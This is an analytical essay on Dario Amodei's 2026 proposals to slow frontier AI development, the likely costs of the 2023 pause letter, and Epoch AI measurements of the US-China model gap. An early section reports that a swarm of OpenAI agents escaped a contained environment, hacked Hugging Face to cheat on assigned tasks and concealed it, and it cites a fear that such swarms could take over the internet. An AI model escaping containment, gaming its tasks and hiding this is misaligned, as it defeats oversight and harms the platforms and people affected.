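In 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies began calling for slower progress themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September. He wants American companies to slow down, but by no more than their lead over China allows. He has since said he would support a complete halt only if China joined it and other countries could verify that China had stopped.

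### Why Amodei wants slower progress

Amodei still thinks that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense". The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Shyam Sankar had made a similar point to the Senate when he asked what would be different at the end of a six-month pause. Amodei's answer now is that today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and that an extra year or two of studying them, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

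Two developments changed Amodei's mind. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then speed up the next round. He wrote that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was an incident that summer at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked the platform. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the agents did this to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed it. The damage was small. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

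That forecast is much less certain than the incident, and Amodei presents it as a worry and gives no calculation for it. But the incident is better evidence than anything FLI had in 2023, because a leading company lost control of its agents.

### The three steps

Amodei distinguishes "pacing" from pausing. Companies would go on training models, but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

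1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked. They would need help from governments, because the law makes some of this coordination difficult.
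3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The word "pacing" came from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published in July. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. They were asking for the option to slow down, and Amodei went further by saying that companies should use it.

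On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The legislation would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit outside evaluators. It would also set a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, and slow frontier AI development more generally.

### If China continues

Amodei argued that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his essay's warning that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could overtake them. Those projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if the projects avoided those risks, Amodei argued, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

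This limit may be tighter than Amodei would like, because he hopes for a delay of a year or two. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, the six-month lead that Eric Schmidt estimated would be gone after a year, and the slowdown would have delayed American progress by only six months.

Amodei therefore needs to slow China as well. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes Amodei's request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". Amodei also asked for action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. If such controls also halved China's pace, the gap in the example would stay the same and the slowdown could continue.

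Anthropic had been making this case for some time. Tarun Chhabra, who testified for the company at a Senate hearing in December 2025, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei backs three chip bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) in Part 2 of his essay. He also argues there that the American advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

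Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He argues that China could be ahead in robotics and America in cyber defence, and that a better model does not give a country the capacity to manufacture drones. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. The passage he quotes largely answers this second objection, since Amodei treats loss of control and military domination as alternative outcomes. The first objection is more serious, because unless we know which abilities matter, nobody can calculate how much of a lead America could give up by pausing.

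The condition may also be stricter than necessary. *America First*, an essay prompted by the employees' statement, points out that coordination is needed only if China would otherwise overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit. If so, the United States could slow down by more than its present lead before China overtook it.

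### The December statement

Amodei discussed a full pause in a post on X on 6 December. He said that the American industry should not stop unless China did, and that the chance of China joining a global pause was "very low" but "we should try", according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that the freeze would also have to be verifiable. Amodei doubted that an agreement would last even if countries reached one, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

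He thought a less formal slowdown was more realistic. Democracies would regulate their own companies and restrict China through security measures and export controls. They would also limit distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China would restrain its own developers because advanced AI could threaten the Communist Party. Whether China would do so depends on how its leaders see their interests, and its commerce ministry had dismissed the September essay as evidence that America wanted "technological hegemony".

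Reuters reports Amodei as saying that a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two, but EconoTimes attributes a gain of one or two years to the broader package of controls, in an optimistic scenario. If controls alone could gain that much time, a joint pause would have to last longer than that to be worth negotiating.

The December post is also hard to reconcile with Part 2, where Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" six days earlier. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. A verified joint pause would address the first reason but still delay the benefits. By saying that countries should still try for one, he implied that the extra time for safety work could be worth that delay.

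### Who endorsed the essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned four days before the September essay and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Within 24 hours of the essay, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei, according to Martin.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed with the call for a slowdown but committed themselves to very little. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing development. OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards, and Altman said that safety concerns would also delay the company's stock market listing. Both delays set the company back,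 but neither is a promise to train models more slowly. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, and xAI then trained a model well beyond the letter's limit.

Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that everyone stop. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure, and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay appeared.

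The research group AI Impacts finds this excuse unconvincing. Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all say that AI poses a huge risk, and they could presumably arrange a mutual pause if they decided to. AI Impacts acknowledges that China's leader would also have to agree, but asks whether anyone has found that he can't be reasoned with. Amodei can point to the legal obstacles to coordination between rivals, which Alaga and Schuett identified in 2023. Because of these obstacles, the companies need the government's permission to hold back together, but the obstacles don't prevent any one company from slowing down by itself.

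### What Anthropic did alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which had been its strongest promise to act alone. The measures it has since taken alone are much smaller. In September, it committed to working with outside evaluators, and it has begun doing so.

On 30 November Anthropic added a waiting period: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

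Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe course was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Anthropic's models, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

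Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step". Its small size fits Amodei's general position that a country can slow down only by the length of its lead. The same limit applies to a company that wants to stay ahead of OpenAI. But this reasoning also means that outsiders will learn little from Anthropic's actions about whether it would accept a slowdown that seriously hurt it. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

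### American objections

The venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, responded that companies were already free to slow down. Anthropic's delay of its next model shows he was partly right. But one company slowing down does not slow its rivals, and Amodei was asking the government to make it possible for all of them to slow down at once.

Speaker Mike Johnson objected that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge. This is a good argument against a US-only pause, which Amodei also opposes. It is weaker against a slowdown that ends before the lead runs out, unless Johnson thinks America needs every month of its lead. Trump came close to saying so that week when he posted that whoever wins AI wins. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, argued that a slowdown was "nearly impossible" for reasons Amodei himself had given.

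Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, which anyone can download and modify for free. Leavy thought that Amodei's plan threatened both, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. China was already ahead in open-weight models, and users had downloaded its Qwen model three billion times in six months. Strict rules on releasing models could make it harder for American companies to catch up, although American caution did not create China's lead. Amodei's limit on slowing down does not protect against this, because it concerns how capable the best models are rather than which models people use.

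Other critics doubted that Anthropic should have any say in the matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei's later outline for legislation partly addresses this objection, although a law that slowed everyone down could also help the leader stay ahead.

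In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories, who included Max Tegmark, accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited the commitments Anthropic had dropped in February.

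Amodei's defence, repeated in Part 2, is that a successful company with good safety practices pushes its rivals to copy them. He concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still have some of this influence. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, argued from the second concession that if Anthropic could improve the industry's standards from second place, it would need a strong reason to keep pushing the frontier. Amodei's reason is that the leader has more influence, but he offers no way to weigh that gain against the faster progress it causes.

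### How this differs from the opposition in 2023

Amodei and the critics of the 2023 letter agree that the United States should not pause alone and that China would probably not join a pause. Amodei calls the chance of China joining "very low", which is hardly less pessimistic than Jason Matheny's description, "close to impossible".

Matheny and Amodei disagree about whether an unlikely agreement is worth seeking. Matheny doubted that America would know how to use the time a pause would provide, so even a successful negotiation would have achieved little. Amodei thinks that time has become very valuable, and a small chance of a large benefit can justify an attempt if failure would do little harm. Scott Alexander had pointed out that America could keep developing AI while it negotiated.

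Negotiating might still harm the United States if China demanded advanced chips in return for a pause. Amodei wants to keep the export controls during the talks, because they would allow the United States to slow down even if the talks failed. But keeping them also leaves American negotiators with less to offer.

If China refuses to pause, Amodei's policy looks much like Matheny's, with chip controls abroad and regulation at home. It differs more sharply from the position of Mike Rounds, who wanted to protect the American lead, because Amodei would give up some of that lead for safety.

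## What the 2023 pause would have cost American companies

Under the letter's terms, a pause would have run from late March to late September 2023. It would have delayed training only at companies that were about to train a model beyond GPT-4. Google was probably one of them. OpenAI said it was not training a successor to GPT-4, Anthropic was raising money for a model it had not yet built, and most other developers, American and foreign, were far below the limit.

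### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Sam Altman responded to the letter at an MIT event on 13 April. An early version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Altman said this was wrong and that the company would not start "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). The Decoder updated the article on 8 June, when the proposed six-month pause would have been almost half over.

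Business Insider reported that he also told the audience OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 after training it and before releasing it. Training must therefore have ended by mid-September 2022. If both statements are true, OpenAI had already gone at least seven months without starting on GPT-5, longer than the shortest pause FLI wanted.

However, Altman was talking about a product name, not an amount of computing power. He said OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4", and any of these could have involved a large training run. Work on a successor could also have begun later that summer. The models OpenAI released afterwards don't show whether either happened. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and that GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, took 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Epoch AI infers many such figures from test scores, and when it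 tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the first OpenAI model whose estimate exceeds GPT-4's by more than that factor.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not seem to be counting on larger models. In April 2023 he said that the era of giant models was ending and that "we'll make them better in other ways" (Meyer, 2023). A pause that limited training compute would have allowed most of that work, though one that limited what models can do might not have.

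Google had more to lose. Google (2023) said at its developer conference in May that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training" and already showed abilities that earlier models lacked. It released the first versions in December. Epoch AI estimates that the largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, about 2.4 times as much as GPT-4. The estimate is rough, but even if it were 2.2 times too high, Gemini 1.0 Ultra would still have taken slightly more compute than GPT-4.

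A pause might not have delayed Gemini by the full six months. At a steady rate, the training run would have reached GPT-4's total training compute after 42 per cent of its length. Google could have trained up to that point, saved the model and resumed in late September. The delay would have depended on when the run began and how fast it went, and Google disclosed neither. Its representatives would not tell AIwire (2023) whether they were using the company's newest AI chip. If Gemini was not going to exceed GPT-4's total until September, Google would have lost almost no time. But a regulator might have forbidden any run designed to exceed that total. Google would then have had to stop at once, and the release could have been delayed until June 2024.

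Anthropic's plans show how much depended on how the limit was defined. In April, TechCrunch obtained slides that Anthropic was showing to investors. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* quotes TechCrunch's account of the planned model, tentatively called Claude-Next. It was to be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the time and require a billion dollars of spending over 18 months. The pause would have forbidden a model that capable. But Anthropic expected to need about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to another extract in a forum post, *Anthropic is raising even more funds and the pitch deck seems scary*. That is roughly half of what Epoch AI now estimates for GPT-4, so a limit on compute might have allowed the model.

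TechCrunch mistakenly described 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as several orders of magnitude more than the biggest existing models had used, which was understandable because OpenAI kept GPT-4's figure secret. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, used about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, too close to GPT-4's figure to say which was larger. It is also unclear how much of the training Anthropic did before October 2023.

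### American companies with room to grow

Meta could have kept training models throughout the pause. It released Llama 2 in July 2023 and reported that the largest version had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the parameters times the tokens, which gives about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 4 per cent of GPT-4's estimated total. Llama 3.1, Meta's first model above GPT-4's level on Epoch AI's list, came out a year later. Meta may have been planning that run during the summer of 2023, but it had many smaller runs to do first.

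Microsoft relied on OpenAI for its most advanced models. Their contract barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI unit, called the cap "a big limitation". It is unclear whether the cap already applied in 2023. If it did, the contract already ruled out most of what a pause would have forbidden Microsoft, and a pause would have hurt the company mainly through any delay to OpenAI's next model.

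Elon Musk's company xAI was just starting when the pause was proposed. In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he had quietly incorporated xAI in March 2023, days before he supported the letter, and had recruited researchers for months before announcing the company on 12 July. The filing argued that a moratorium would have stalled OpenAI "while all others, most notably Musk, caught up".

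The two companies were in litigation, which is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's account of Musk's motives. The order of events is also uncertain, since Robertson (2026), reporting from the trial, wrote that Musk signed shortly before he incorporated xAI. When asked at the trial why he had not disclosed his plans, Musk called the pause letter "just an open, non-binding letter". KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the case concerned whether OpenAI had broken promises to remain a nonprofit, so the verdict is not evidence of why Musk signed. The effect on xAI is easier to judge, because it was still hiring its first researchers and had no model in training for the pause to stop.

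### Developers abroad

No foreign developer for which figures are available was close to the limit. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-4 in January 2024, and the French company Mistral, founded in the spring of 2023, released Mistral Large in February 2024. These releases came four or five months after a six-month pause would have ended, and each model used a little over half of GPT-4's estimated compute. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The institute reported 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, which by the same rule of thumb implies about 18 per cent of GPT-4's estimated compute.

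| Developer | Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (US) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.4 | Epoch AI, rough estimate |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 | Epoch AI, rough estimate |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.8 | Epoch AI, rough estimate |
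| Zhipu (China) | GLM-4 | Jan 2024 | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.6 | Epoch AI, estimate from size and data |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.5 | Epoch AI, rough estimate |
| Inflection AI (US) | Inflection-2 | Nov 2023 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.5 | Reported by the company |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Falcon 180B | Sept 2023 | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.2 | Estimate from size and data |
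| Meta (US) | Llama 2 | July 2023 | 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.04 | Estimate from size and data |

The evidence is weakest for Baidu and Alibaba. Epoch AI's list of 33 models that probably took at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train runs to mid-2025 and includes none from either company. But Epoch AI could not confidently exclude another 22 models, and it is unclear what either company was training in the summer of 2023. Baidu might therefore have been closer to the limit than the other Chinese developers. This is less likely for Alibaba, because even Qwen3-Max, which it released in September 2025, took only 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP according to an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative.

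### Why a worldwide limit would have fallen on American companies

If every developer in the world had obeyed the pause, Google would have had to interrupt or postpone training a model that used 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4. The Technology Innovation Institute could still have trained Falcon 180B exactly as it did.

This would have happened to almost any developer behind OpenAI. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and FLI used an estimate that it took eight times as much compute as the next largest model. A developer with an eighth of GPT-4's compute that doubled it in six months, in line with the long-term trend Epoch AI measured, would have reached about a quarter of GPT-4's level by the end of the pause. Many Chinese developers were even further behind, since the largest training run for which Ding and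 Xiao gave a figure used about a fiftieth of GPT-4's compute.

For the first six months, a joint pause would have protected the American lead hardly any better than a US-only pause. Only a joint pause would have stopped foreign developers from going beyond GPT-4, but they were probably not going to do that within six months anyway. This weakens a common reply to the critics, that the pause was supposed to include everyone. The reply becomes stronger the longer the pause lasts, because more foreign developers would reach GPT-4's level and have to stop.

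If the limit had applied to what models could do, foreign developers could have "caught up" with GPT-4, as OpenAI complained, but the same limit would have prevented them from surpassing it.

A limit on compute would have been less strict, because of the efficiency gains FLI had predicted. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a fifth of GPT-4's total, but scores 139 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with GPT-4's 126. American companies could have done the same, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scores 140. If the pause had lasted for years, companies would have competed more on efficiency, where America's much larger stock of chips would have been less of an advantage.

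FLI could have avoided this effect by asking every developer to stop at its current level, but that would have covered far more companies than the "very small pool of actors" FLI had in mind. The followers would have had to accept staying behind, and many models no more dangerous than GPT-4 would have been stopped too. The threshold made sense if the aim was to delay the riskiest systems, and it put the burden on American companies because they were about to build those systems.

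### What the paused companies would have lost

The pause would have delayed Google's Gemini by up to six months. OpenAI could not have begun training a successor to GPT-4 before late September, which may have made little difference if GPT-5 was as far off as Altman implied. A six-month halt could have used up a third of Anthropic's 18-month schedule for Claude-Next. But Anthropic would first have had to raise the money and prepare the training run, and it could have done both during the pause.

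Companies would also have kept paying for chips they had reserved. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The same document puts the 2023 price of a one-year rental of an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip, at about $3 an hour. A company that had reserved 10,000 H100s for one large training run and left them idle for six months would have wasted about $130 million (10,000 chips × $3 × 4,392 hours). That would have been a serious loss for Anthropic, which spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

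No sensible company would have left its chips idle during a pause. The final training run, which produces the finished model, is only one use for them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, and that in 2024 most of its computing power for research and development went to experiments rather than final runs. If this was also true in 2023, a pause would have blocked less than half of OpenAI's research computing. The company could have moved the spare chips to smaller experiments or to serving customers. The cost of the chips would have been the difference in value between a frontier run and the next best use, and nobody outside the companies has the figures to calculate it.

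American companies might have lost staff during a pause. In its court filing, OpenAI described a growing struggle to keep "scarce top talent", and said that xAI had attracted researchers with the promise of building a rival. Some people join a leading laboratory to work on the most powerful models, and a halt would have made the job less attractive. Under a worldwide pause they could not have found that work at another company either, but a US-only pause would have given them a reason to look abroad. There is no good evidence on how many would have gone.

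The effect on investors is just as hard to estimate, and could have been larger. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning only about $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count, so their investors were paying largely for what later models might earn. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years, and told investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". A pause with no end date would have badly weakened that pitch. A six-month pause that applied to all its rivals might have had little effect on it, because Anthropic would still have had the same chance of building one of the best models by 2026.

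In late September 2023, just after the six-month pause would have ended, Amazon agreed to invest $1.25 billion in Anthropic, with an option to raise this to $4 billion. Patel (2023), in *Amazon Anthropic*, thought much of the money was probably credit for Amazon's cloud services. The deal suggests that investors were keen on Anthropic when there was no pause. If Anthropic had been unable to train its next model, Amazon might have waited or asked for better terms, but it might also have seen a chance to invest while a leading competitor was paused.

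### What they would have kept

During a pause, companies could have continued nearly all of their existing business. OpenAI could have kept selling access to GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Google's new AI products did not require a model more powerful than GPT-4 either. At its May conference, Google announced more than 25 products and features that used its existing model, PaLM 2. It had moved its chatbot, Bard, to PaLM 2 and was adding AI to Gmail, its office software and its search engine.

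Companies could also have kept fine-tuning existing models, which means training them further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Google had made one version of PaLM 2 for medicine, which it said reasoned inaccurately nine times less often than the original, and another for computer security. It had also made a version small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. Companies could have kept making models cheaper to run and trained new ones up to GPT-4's level.

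The paused companies would also have kept learning from their customers. OpenAI argued in its filing that releasing products teaches a developer what it cannot learn about its models in the laboratory. During a pause, millions of people would still have been showing OpenAI where GPT-4 failed. Researchers could have used those failures, along with the results of smaller experiments, to plan a better training run for October. So a six-month halt in training would probably have set the companies back by less than six months.

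Customers would hardly have noticed the pause while it lasted. No company released a model clearly above GPT-4's estimated compute until Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced more than two months after the pause would have ended. The harm would have come later, when better models arrived behind schedule.

### Who might have gained

A pause would have redistributed the lead among American companies as well as reducing it. Meta, xAI and Inflection AI, a start-up that Suleyman had co-founded, were all behind OpenAI and could have used the six months to get closer. Inflection-2, released in November 2023, was trained with about half of GPT-4's estimated compute, so Inflection could have trained it legally while OpenAI waited. These companies could also have recruited restless researchers from the paused laboratories, and they might have attracted some of the investment that would otherwise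 have gone to the leaders.

The pause could have helped or hurt Anthropic. The company was behind OpenAI in March 2023, so it had room to improve before it reached the pause's limit. But it also planned to build something far better than GPT-4, and the pause would have delayed that.

If the measure is the best American model's lead over the best foreign one, gains for these companies would not have made up for the loss to the United States, because another American company catching up with GPT-4 would not widen that lead. Those gains would have mattered more to anyone who wanted several strong American developers or worried about one company having too much power.

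OpenAI might also have gained, despite its complaint about being stalled. It had the best model on the market and no successor in training, while Google, its most dangerous competitor, was training a larger model, Gemini. If a pause had delayed Gemini until mid-2024, OpenAI would have had up to six more months to sell GPT-4 without a stronger rival.

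## How long a paused leader stays ahead

The Future of Life Institute thought six months was too short for foreign developers to catch up, while Mike Rounds feared it was long enough to do real damage. Which of them was right depends on how far behind those developers were and how quickly they would have narrowed the gap if the leader had paused. Epoch AI has the best data on both because it scores American and Chinese models on a single scale.

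### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Developers report different benchmarks, and some are much harder than others, so a plain average would mislead. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the alternative, a method called item response theory. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope, s, which describes how sharply scores rise around that point. Each model has a single capability, C. Its expected score is

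1 / (1 + e<sup>−s(C − D)</sup>)

and Epoch AI picks the values that best fit all the results together. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by taking the best Chinese model available on a given day and finding how long ago the best American model was no better. It counts scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

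The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. That model was probably DeepSeek-V2, the only Chinese release that month with a score. But Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results come in, and in its September 2026 figures, DeepSeek-V2 scores 124.6 and GPT-4 scores 126.2, so they are no longer within a point of each other. On the newer figures, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B matched GPT-4 in June 2024, and its Qwen2.5-72B became the first Chinese model to score higher that September. Chinese developers therefore took between 14 and 18 months to catch up with GPT-4, depending on which figures are used and whether catching up means matching its score or exceeding it.

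For the 2023 proposal, that wait matters more than the seven-month average because the pause would have held the leaders at GPT-4's level. When the proposed six months ended, the best Chinese models on the index scored about 112, roughly 14 points below GPT-4 and slightly below Meta's Llama 2. The index has no scores for Baidu's models, which may have been stronger. With that reservation, FLI was right that six months was too short for Chinese developers to catch up.

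This evidence is stronger because American models improved little in the year after GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, which took the lead at the end of February 2024, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 had a year earlier. The leading American score therefore barely changed for most of the time Chinese developers were catching up, much as it would have during a pause, and they still needed more than a year.

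Later American models kept their lead for less time. The table shows how long it took a Chinese model to beat several record-holders, using Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026. Kimi comes from the start-up Moonshot, and GLM from Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to score higher | Released | Wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B | Sept 2024 | 18 |
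| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 6 |
| o1-mini | Sept 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 7 |

When Chinese models have beaten an American record-holder released since GPT-4, they have taken between about four and nine months to do so. A six-month halt would therefore have put the American lead at much greater risk in these years than in 2023. But American companies kept releasing stronger models during those months, and Chinese developers could learn from them. If the Americans had stopped, Chinese developers might have taken longer to catch up.

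### The gap in 2026

Several measurements from 2026 put the gap between the leading American and Chinese models at four to eight months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that from January to late May the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its test was generous, counting an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated reruns of the data. Requiring the open model to have a higher central score raised the lag to six months. The average difference was eight points, which is about seven months of progress at the rate the top American score has been rising, about 14 points a year.

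The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found a similar gap, scoring the model within a point of GPT-5, which was then eight months old. But DeepSeek no longer had China's best model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same week, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 Pro, which was six months old.

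Moonshot narrowed the gap again in July with Kimi K3, which scored between two OpenAI models from February and March. These dates put the lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months, according to scaling01. A comparison of the two countries' long-term trends gives about six months.

All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. As scaling01 points out, one can also estimate when the follower will reach the leader's present level. The example is Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, with an estimated score of 161. If recent trends continue, Moonshot and Z.ai will each reach that score about nine months after the announcement. The trend for Chinese record-holders as a group gives 11 months. These projections have wide margins of error, but they are more relevant to a pause than the backward-looking figures, because a country considering a pause needs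 to know how long its present position will last.

### What scores and release dates leave out

The choice of tests can change the measured lag by a factor of three or more. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30. None of the 35 tested hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

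Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Such tuning would make the Chinese lag look smaller than it is. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, so it is uncertain which month a Chinese model matched it.

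Release dates also distort the measured lag, which grows by a day every day that Chinese developers release nothing new, then drops suddenly when the next model appears. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3, so the lag by Epoch AI's method had grown from about five months in July to almost seven, even though Chinese developers had presumably kept making progress over the summer.

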